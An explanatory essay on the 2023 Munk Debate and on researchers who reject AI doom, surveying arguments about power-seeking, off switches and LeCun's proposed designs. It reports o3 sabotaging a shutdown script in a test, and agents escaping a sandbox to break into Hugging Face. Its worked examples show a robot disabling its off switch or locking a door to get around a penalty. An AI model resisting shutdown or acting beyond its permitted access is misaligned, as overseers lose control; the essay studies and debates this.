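# Machine learning researchers who reject AI doom: LeCun, Ng, Mitchell and the 2023 Munk Debate

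## The Munk Debate of June 2023: who argued what, and how the audience voted

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI poses an existential threat, meaning one that could kill all humans or ruin civilisation beyond recovery. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the neural-network methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now think the threat is real, but LeCun does not. Neither do Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-teaching company Coursera. Such sceptics consider the threat negligible or not worth acting on now, though many worry a good deal about AI's other harms.

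The argument is old, but it became public after November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Both are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and more than a thousand technologists signed it. On 30 May hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems.

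The signatories were thinking more about future systems than about ChatGPT. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), could do roughly any intellectual task that a person can. Superintelligence would be much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and much of the fear is that somebody might build a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment.

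### The motion and the four debaters

The Munk Debates, a Toronto series that a charitable foundation has run since 2008, hosted the two camps at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall on 22 June 2023. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the Mila institute, argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, argued against it with Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. Ng was not on stage. Mitchell had argued much the same side against the computer scientist Stuart Russell in February 2021, in a podcast episode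 announced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining existential risk as the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Under that definition, a catastrophe that killed one person in a hundred would not necessarily count.

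The motion gave no date or probability. Tegmark told the hall that his side was only arguing that the risk "is not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". The blog post *Munk Debate on AI* (2025) pointed out that the dispute was then hardly about the motion as worded. LeCun likened the danger to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million. A risk that small is both negligible and above zero, so both men could have been right.

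### The case for the motion

Tegmark began by arguing that the damage one technology can do has grown exponentially, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, and that superhuman AI would continue the trend. Engineers make most inventions safe by refining them after failures. He thought this method worked for weak technologies but was unsuitable for one whose failure could be final.

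He described three routes to disaster, most clearly when Griffiths (2023) interviewed all four speakers before the event. One is rogue AI, where a system relentlessly pursues a goal that turns out not to match ours and people die as a by-product, much as humans have wiped out species by clearing rainforest for money. Another is malicious use. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly is no safer than its owner, he said, and some owners want to kill as many people as they can.

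Tegmark thought the remaining route, in which humans are outcompeted, was the most obvious and the least discussed. He argued that superhuman AI by definition does every job better than people, so companies that keep their human workers lose to those that replace them, and companies with a human chief executive lose to those with an AI in charge. The same pressure then reaches armies and governments. This can happen without anyone wanting it. People end up with no control and no economic use, which Tegmark called the first step towards extinction for a species.

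Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who reviewed the debate for the podcast MLST, objected that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. The objection is fair to much of what he said about rogue AI, which relied mostly on the word "superhuman". It is less fair to the competition argument, in which a firm might take each step for ordinary commercial reasons. Tegmark's opponents answered that argument by doubting that adopting AI guarantees better results. They also noted that people had feared writing would harm their memory and calculators their arithmetic, and had adapted both times. Tegmark's side replied that when machines first outdid human muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, but a machine better at both would leave them nowhere to move. That reply holds only if such a machine arrives, which Mitchell did not expect.

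Bengio's case rested partly on his own change of mind. He had worked on neural networks for decades without worrying much about superhuman machines, and told Griffiths that he had begun to think the danger through only in the preceding few months, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The recent gains had come from scaling existing methods with more computing power and data, not from a scientific discovery. He compared current systems to human intuition, which is quick, often good and sometimes completely wrong. He thought they still lacked the slower deliberation in which a person checks a thought before speaking, but many groups were working on that gap and might close it in a few years or a few decades.

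Bengio said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were twenty years away, because societies prepare slowly, and he cited the decades of weak action on climate change as an example. He also argued that digital machines would have an advantage over equally capable brains, since many computers can share what one of them has learned. He added that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself.

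Karl von Wendt, who openly favoured Bengio and Tegmark's side, at first gave Bengio's probability of catastrophe as 10 to 50 percent in his commentary *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). Bengio wrote in to correct it. The figure was the probability of superhuman AI, not of catastrophe, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to safety research.

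### The case against

LeCun and Mitchell both rejected the claim that AI poses an existential threat, but their reasons were hard to reconcile. LeCun expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually and thought engineers would make them safe. Mitchell thought such machines were too far off to be worth planning for.

LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He compared the demand for a safety plan to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet. Nobody can say in detail how to secure human-level AI, he argued, because nobody has yet invented the design that will produce it. He also expected it to arrive gradually. Researchers would first build something about as clever as a mouse, run it inside a closed computing environment where they could switch it off, and correct its behaviour before building something cleverer. If they found it impossible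 to make safe, they would stop. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers took seriously in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous. He added that machines, unlike humans and chimpanzees, would not necessarily have a drive to dominate others.

LeCun conceded to Griffiths that existing LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He did not believe scaling would do this, and expected other designs to replace LLMs within five years. He proposed a system with built-in objectives and safety constraints that govern its behaviour. He admitted in the same interview that no one had built such a system and that he did not know whether it would work, but said he was not worried.

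Bengio replied during the debate that LeCun, by proposing solutions, had accepted that there was a problem to fix. The nuclear-car example also has a weakness. It shows that people abandon a dangerous technology when the danger is obvious and the rewards are modest, but Tegmark's competition argument is about a technology that is profitable at every step, where whoever stops first loses business to competitors who continue.

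Mitchell argued that fears of extinction were ungrounded speculation and that researchers had been wrongly predicting superintelligent machines since the 1950s and 1960s. She asked the audience to imagine someone calling for a halt to vaccines because of unfounded guesses about their dangers. She also told Griffiths that stories about what AI can already do needed checking. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. Mitchell said that the model could not access the web and that a person had typed in the prompts, suggested using a hired worker and carried out the steps.

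On stage, Mitchell attacked a scenario in which a machine smarter than humans in every respect misreads a request, such as one to fix the climate, so badly that it kills everyone. She said such a machine would lack common sense, and so would not be smarter in every respect. According to iNFOnews' *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*, a Canadian Press report from the hall, she added that nobody would give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI with such gaps. She also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. She limited her claim to the foreseeable future, without giving a number of years, and when asked about AI in 500 years, she said there was no way she could answer.

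### The exchange on malicious use

The sceptics conceded most on misuse, which also requires fewer assumptions than the other routes to catastrophe because the machine doesn't need its own goals. Bengio made it his main point. He said that once very capable AI is easy to obtain, someone with bad intentions or a poor understanding of the technology will almost certainly give it instructions that lead to a major catastrophe. He could not see how the other side had arrived at such tiny probabilities. Tegmark gave the example of an AI that does a year's worth of research in hours, which could design a biological weapon far faster than its user could alone. He asked LeCun directly how anyone would prevent this if the most powerful systems were open for all to use, as LeCun had been recommending.

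LeCun replied that bad people have misused tools since the first bone club, and that others have always found countermeasures. "There's many more good guys who can use the same, more powerful AI," he told the hall. In the interview he had said that the good side was also better funded. His example was social media, where companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech, and the share caught automatically had grown a great deal. He conceded that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but saw no reason to think this would always be true with AI.

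Mitchell argued that a terrorist group could attempt a devastating attack with or without AI, because information about making weapons is already online. She said that an attacker would have to get through layer after layer of complex institutions and technologies that protect people, and that ending civilisation this way would take a highly improbable series of events. Yet when Griffiths asked which of her opponents' arguments she found most credible, she answered, "I think the bad actor scenario is the only plausible one." She added that she did not believe AI provides any destructive power that existing technology lacks.

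Neither reply settles the matter. Defenders can partly undo the harm in LeCun's example, since a moderator can delete a post an hour after it appears, but nobody can recall a pathogen. Open release also weakens his claim that the good side will have the stronger AI. If everyone can download the same model, the defenders' advantage has to come from numbers, money and computing power, and those help only where defence is about as easy as attack. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Bengio and Tegmark, also objected that good people can use powerful, obedient AI against bad people only if somebody has worked out how to make it obedient, which is the alignment problem.

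Mitchell's point about online information assumes that would-be attackers lack information. If they lack skill instead, a system that can coach them through the work improves their chances even when every fact it uses is public. Her appeal to resilience is stronger, because Bengio and Tegmark gave reasons to expect a terrible attack but said much less about why civilisation would never recover from it.

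### The vote

The Munk Debates poll the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains support wins, even if it remains in the minority. Before the speeches, 67 percent backed the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds.

Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, reports that the voting application failed during the second poll, that Griffiths then tried a show of hands, and that he finally told the audience all ticket buyers would receive a ballot by email within 24 hours. He called it a draw for the time being. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage and got almost a tie.

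Von Wendt reported the first figure to circulate, which was 61 percent for the motion and 39 percent against. The organisers later posted a tally of 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for the side opposing the motion. Some accounts, including Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, give a four-point gain, and rounding may explain the difference.

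| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, first reported figure | 61% | 39% |
| After, official tally | 64% | 36% |

LeCun and Mitchell won the debate under its rules, but nearly two thirds of those who voted at the end still thought that AI poses an existential threat.

Whether opinion moved at all is doubtful. Nobody has published the number of voters, so suppose for illustration that 1,000 people answered each poll, and treat them as two separate random samples. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically shifts the result, is then

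√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points. A swing of three points is roughly one and a half standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they rule out luck.

That calculation is only a guide. If just 300 people returned the email ballot, the standard error rises to about 3 points and the swing is no larger than the noise. But many of the same people presumably voted both times, in which case the error depends on how many of them switched. If the same 1,000 people voted twice, and 30 switched away from the motion while nobody switched to it, the standard error would be about half a point and the shift would be real. If 130 switched away and 100 switched to it, the net change would be the same but the standard error would be about 1.5 points, making the result borderline. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience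 had changed their opinions, but 3 points is the net movement, and the share who switched could be much higher.

No formula corrects for who chose to reply. People who answer an email the next day may differ from people who vote by phone from their seats, and anyone who came on a friend's ticket may never have received a ballot. The vote is no evidence of which side is right, and because the turnout is unknown, it is only weak evidence of which side argued better.

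### How the two sides talked past each other

Byrnes thought that part of the trouble lay in the debate itself, and that both sides kept answering questions the motion had not asked.

All four speakers argued about how soon dangerous AI might come and whether LLMs would lead to it. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be five to twenty years away. By Byrnes's reading, LeCun gave similar dates for human-level AI but expected it to come from a different kind of system than LLMs, and only Mitchell put it beyond the foreseeable future. The motion set no deadline. Byrnes remarked that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to strike in 2123, nobody would refuse to call it an existential threat.

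The speakers also slid from whether a threat exists to policy questions: whether governments should regulate, whether laboratories should pause and whether companies should publish their models. A person can hold any combination of views on these questions. Byrnes, for example, rated the danger very high but was mildly against a proposed ban on large training runs.

Byrnes also noticed that the sides disagreed about whether to count safety work that nobody has done yet. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark said people must admit the threat so that engineers would deal with it. Similarly, an outside observer may think fires are not much of a danger because they rarely destroy whole cities, while the fire chief, whose work keeps them rare, thinks about them all day. Byrnes accepted that this explains some of the disagreement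 between LeCun and Bengio, but not most of it. LeCun believed that the ordinary habits of engineers and companies would be enough. Bengio did not, and said at the end of the debate that he would redirect his research towards safety or harmless applications such as health care.

Bengio has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence and was published in January 2025 and again in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI designed to be safe. Tegmark had earlier asked for a pause, but in October 2025 his Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

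## Whether an intelligent machine would want power

At the 2023 Munk Debate, LeCun said that machines need not have a drive to dominate. He had made the same argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, which means the goal has to come from somewhere other than intelligence. In animals, they argued, natural selection supplied it by wiring survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence also helped individuals among our primate ancestors win social dominance, which is why people tend to confuse intelligence with dominance. AI systems never evolved, so they did not need a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

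LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over access to them. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight. They concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The animals show that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to rule, but not which kind of creature engineers will build. LeCun and Zador's argument also rests on a premise that the worried researchers share, that intelligence can serve any goal. This is in substance the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. LeCun and Zador found it reassuring because people choose the goals, while Stuart Russell found it alarming because people can choose badly and a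 machine will not correct a bad goal just because it is intelligent.

### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the article online, and Russell replied in the comments that a machine could become dangerous without any drive for power. He described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only by fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals share useful steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

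Suppose a milder robot can only disable its own off switch. It gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so a robot that maximises expected reward disables it.

LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Such a term, or guardrail, might subtract a penalty p whenever the robot disables its switch. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − p, so any penalty above 0.1 brings its value below 0.9.

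| The robot's choice | Value without a guardrail | Value with a penalty of 0.2 for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0.8 |
| Lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch | 1 | 1 |

The difficulty is in the last row. Locking the door has the same effect as disabling the switch, but it carries no penalty because the designers did not list it. If they add doors to the list, the robot will choose the best route still missing from it. A broader rule against anything that makes shutdown less likely would cover the door, but many harmless actions also change that chance a little, so someone would have to define which effects count. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, said more generally that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

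Zador objected that attacking people is seldom the best plan, because they may retaliate. If there is a 15 percent chance that people notice the tampering and scrap the robot, tampering is worth only 0.85, so the robot leaves the switch alone. This deterrent works only while people can catch the machine, so it is weakest against a superintelligence. LeCun added that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived. That is true of fetching coffee, but a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market never finishes its task.

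### Brakes, corrections and defensive machines

LeCun compared the machine Russell described to a car without brakes. He agreed that such a car would kill people, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He also expected designers to correct objectives as problems appeared. Societies already do this for people through education and law, and for companies through regulation. He argued that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks once the side effects became clear.

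Russell took the same example as proof of his own point. Facebook's system was not especially intelligent, but it reached billions of people, and competent engineers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun had also claimed that an existential threat to humanity would have to be designed as one. Russell answered that nobody designed climate change, which he blamed on fossil-fuel companies pursuing the fixed objective of profit. He wanted engineers to stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that are uncertain what people value, because such machines have a reason to leave alone whatever they are unsure about.

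LeCun said that if all else failed, a second AI built solely to neutralise the dangerous one would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio, who was in effect moderating, took Russell's objection to be that the defensive machine could also have a badly specified objective, and would be armed. LeCun's argument also depends on the defenders knowing which machine to fight and having as much computing power as it has.

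Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle the mismatch between the objectives they write and what they want. He was not sure they could, though he thought it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, but that Russell was not, given the stakes. By the end LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed objective, so objectives must be open to revision. He still doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was badly designed, impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio's last worry was that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to correct them.

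That worry applies to LeCun's plan to correct objectives as he went. A machine pursuing one objective has the same reason to prevent people from replacing that objective as the coffee robot has to protect its switch.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Russell's coffee robot is a single invented case. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to establish how general its behavior is. They cited LeCun and Zador among those who thought such fears came from imagining machines as human, and set out to show that the tendency to seek power has another source.

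They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects a reward in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average runs over many possible reward functions. Power here means how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever goal it might turn out to have.

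Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and the formula gives that state a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. When an agent can either stay in its state or move permanently to one neighbour, the extra option raises the state's power to 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The theorem covers the different ways to shuffle any reward function's rewards among states. Suppose an agent must end up in one of three places, one of them being shutdown, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible arrangements. In the other four, the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown. With a hundred final places, shutdown is best in one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this and applied it to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward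 functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even those that don't resemble the game's score.

So a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any evolved instinct. But the result covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and the paper acknowledged that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. Its statement that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense was a conjecture. Turner's sequel with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the optimality requirement and extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter such as the reward can redirect them towards different outcomes.

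Neither paper solves the deeper problem that developers do not choose a machine's goals at random. The philosopher David Thorstad pressed this objection hardest in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagined choosing between helping an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the number of swaps that favour crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing, like a machine's training, did not assign values at random.

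He also showed that the count depends heavily on how a modeller represents the world. If the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless linked states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. Either such a network would make most machines safe, which seems too easy, or a sensible machine would see that those states are much alike, in which case we learn little about shutdown by counting states.

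Turner has since come to a similar view of counting arguments. Trained neural networks usually do well on new examples, even though the great majority of mathematical functions that fit their training examples would fail on new ones. Someone who only counted the functions would have expected the networks to fail.

Thorstad also distinguished finding power useful from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he wrote, but he would not rob a bank for it. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity, and the theorem does not prove that. It does refute the claim that only evolution could give a machine reasons to seek power. How strong those reasons are in a trained system depends on the training.

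### LeCun's design and the missing code

LeCun had set out his system of built-in objectives in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He described a machine with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and an "intrinsic cost" module, which rates the machine's discomfort in each situation as a single number. The machine plans its actions to keep that number low over the long run. A separate critic, which learns from experience, estimates the future cost. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost hard-wired, so that training could not alter it and the machine would not drift towards bad behaviour. The intrinsic cost might include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as social drives such as pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain.

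This answers part of Russell's worry, since the guardrails are in the machine's basic motives rather than in a list of forbidden actions. But it is somewhat at odds with LeCun's emphasis in 2019 on how easily people could correct a machine's objective, though designers could presumably install a different module in the next version.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thought the proposal left out the hard part. He began with hunger, pain and curiosity. A hungry machine, meaning one that dislikes a low battery, has a reason to secure its own power supply if it works out that people might not recharge it. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. He argued that removing all three would not be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also create such reasons. The machine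 may also need curiosity to learn at all.

The kindly drives are supposed to outweigh this, but LeCun's paper described them in only a few phrases, without code. Byrnes guessed how engineers might build them. People would label video clips by whether the humans in them seem happy, are in pain or are praising the machine. A neural network would learn to predict the labels, and engineers would freeze it inside the cost module. A machine with that module could score extremely well by strapping people to beds on a heroin and morphine drip, since they would be blissful and might keep thanking it.

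Byrnes did not claim that this exact scenario would happen. The frozen network has to judge situations unlike anything in its training clips, and the critic has to judge plans unlike anything the machine has tried. A capable planner searches a huge range of plans for the ones that score best, so it will tend to find cases where the network or the critic is wrong. The unlisted kitchen door is an example of the same problem in a simpler machine. Byrnes allowed that a solution probably exists, because most humans have some working mechanism for kindness, but nobody yet knows how to write it down. He is criticising a guess at what LeCun intends, and LeCun could answer him by publishing a detailed cost function. LeCun told Griffiths that people would build machines "to be subservient to us", but he did not explain how in that remark.

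### Whether understanding is enough

Unlike LeCun, who separated intelligence from goals, Mitchell rejected the coffee robot for a reason that partly tied the two together. Her common-sense argument on stage in 2023 dated back to her 2021 podcast debate with Russell. According to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* (2021), she held that a machine must understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction to be called "truly intelligent".

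Some of this dispute is about the word "intelligent". Russell used it for a system that can steer the future towards many different goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to sensible and helpful. A machine that is powerful in Russell's sense is no safer if we don't call it intelligent.

But Mitchell also predicted that capable machines would grasp what we mean, and this has largely proved true of LLMs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, an example Russell had used in a 2019 book. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The old story of a machine that destroys the world because it takes an order too literally now looks much less likely.

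A commenter on the podcast account made the strongest reply, that people sometimes learn that their parents wanted them to want something else, understand what it was, and still want what they want. A con artist also understands the victim's wishes in detail. Understanding a wish lets a machine fulfil it, but something else has to make the machine care. Mitchell's position therefore requires that the training that produces the understanding also produce the caring. Thorstad's question to GPT-4o cannot test that, because the answer shows only what the model wrote about an imaginary case. The evidence has to come from what systems do when something blocks a task they are trying to finish.

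### What machines have done so far

The non-profit Palisade Research ran such a test in 2025. It gave models simple maths problems on a computer, warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem, and left the shutdown script where they could edit it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

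Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, gave a less alarming explanation. They suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, and found that the resistance disappeared when they stated plainly that the shutdown took priority over the maths. This is evidence against a survival instinct, but Russell's argument never relied on one. A model that removes an obstacle because it still has problems to solve behaves much like his coffee robot. The result also supports LeCun, because one clear sentence worked as a guardrail, at least in a simple setting where the researchers knew which behaviour to forbid.

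A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. AI agents running on the models got out of the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said in its technical report that the actions were unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

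Several outsiders objected to headlines about a rogue AI. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agent had simply cheated: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). LeCun took the same view that autumn. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in an interview (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, called the incidents "totally preventable", and said they did not concern him.

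This is a convincing reply to the idea that machines are developing a lust for power, but it concedes Russell's main point. Russell's robot also does what someone asked, and it causes harm because the request left out something everyone took for granted. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to break into another company. They did it because it helped with the task, and they needed no ambition to do so. LeCun objected in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous enough for Russell's argument to apply, but that is no longer true.

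The incident does not refute his other claim, that competent engineering can contain such systems. The agents did not disempower anyone, OpenAI had deliberately removed some of the safeguards, and stronger containment might have worked. But the claim depends on who does the engineering. In 2019 LeCun thought that only "ridiculously stupid" people would build a powerful machine without proper safeguards. In 2026 he complained that many of the AI laboratories building these machines lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

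## Whether the fear is premature

A sceptic can accept Russell's point about badly chosen objectives and still think it concerns machines that nobody will build for a very long time. People who call the fear premature tend to conflate three claims: that human-level AI is far off, that LLMs cannot lead to it, and that safety work is useless until engineers know the design. Any of these can be true without the others. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, though not through LLMs, and Bengio would worry even if superhuman AI were twenty years away.

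### Mars and the turbojet

Ng's best-known remark on the subject dates from 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot on the planet, so he saw no useful way to worry about crowding there. He was arguing both that the problem is distant and that nobody can work on it yet.

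Russell answered in his 2019 book that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Several companies are trying to build human-level AI, while nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars. Overpopulation would also develop slowly and visibly, so settlers could respond as it happened. Researchers disagree about whether the dangers of AI would be as easy to notice in time.

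LeCun's comparison with turbojets in 1930 doesn't depend on when advanced AI will arrive. He told Griffiths that building helpful machines would be a "difficult, arduous engineering project" and that dangerous ones would find no buyers. He denied only that anyone could do the safety work before the design existed. The turbojet's history partly supports him. Frank Whittle filed his patent in 1930 but did not run an engine until 1937, and a safety committee would have had little to examine before then. But two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, and investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue in the cabin. Aviation was able to learn from its disasters, whereas Tegmark worried that there might be no second attempt with AI.

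The turbojet comparison also depends on what kind of AI engineers build. If human-level AI turns out to be an LLM, the basic technology already exists and the safety work is late. LeCun conceded in 2023 that such a system would be unsafe, so his case for waiting rests on his forecast that something else will replace LLMs.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In his lectures he has backed this up with a rough sum. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry something like 2 million bytes a second, so the brain has received

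16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

The training text of a large LLM contains about the same amount of data, though a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. Counting bytes proves little by itself, since successive moments of vision are nearly identical and children born blind acquire plenty of common sense. Still, the comparison makes it less obvious that text is the richer source.

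AMI Labs builds world models, which learn from cameras and other sensors. These models turn each scene into a compact summary that leaves out unpredictable detail, then predict the next summary from the current one. Predicting the next frame of a street video pixel by pixel would waste computation on details such as fluttering leaves. As in LeCun's 2022 design, a machine would use the predicted summaries to plan its actions, subject to guardrails.

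LeCun also objects to the way LLMs write. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each on the basis of everything before it. Suppose every token has a probability e of sending the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens comes out right is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 percent of the time and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, still argued that compounding errors make LLMs brittle over long tasks.

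The formula assumes that no mistake can be undone. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one wrong 1 percent of the time. With a single attempt at each step, it completes the task correctly about once in 23,000 tries. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets three independent attempts at each, it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. So the ability of LLMs to complete long tasks depends a good deal on whether anything checks their work.

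Goldfeder and colleagues also rejected AGI as a goal, because they consider human intelligence specialised. They pointed out that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess by a computer's standards. They preferred to aim for systems that can quickly learn to surpass people at any task people do, and expected specialised systems to outperform generalists. That goal is no less ambitious than AGI, and a machine that met it would worry Bengio whatever LeCun called it.

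### Mitchell on understanding

Mitchell made her fuller case in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which tries to explain why the field keeps overpromising. Journalists and car companies, for example, had promised self-driving cars for everyone by about 2020.

She blamed several habits of thought. Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus had likened to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. They expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for machines, although computers beat chess champions long before any robot could reliably clear a table. They also give programs and tests names like "reading" and "understanding", then forget how little the programs do of what those words ordinarily mean.

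Finally, Mitchell disputed the idea that intelligence sits in the brain alone. She argued that human thinking is bound up with the body, emotions and culture, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can be separated from them. If that is true of all minds, nobody will ever build a superintelligence that coldly pursues one inhuman goal, and Russell's argument fails regardless of timing. But her evidence comes from people, who evolved, so, like LeCun's example of orangutans, it is an uncertain guide to machines.

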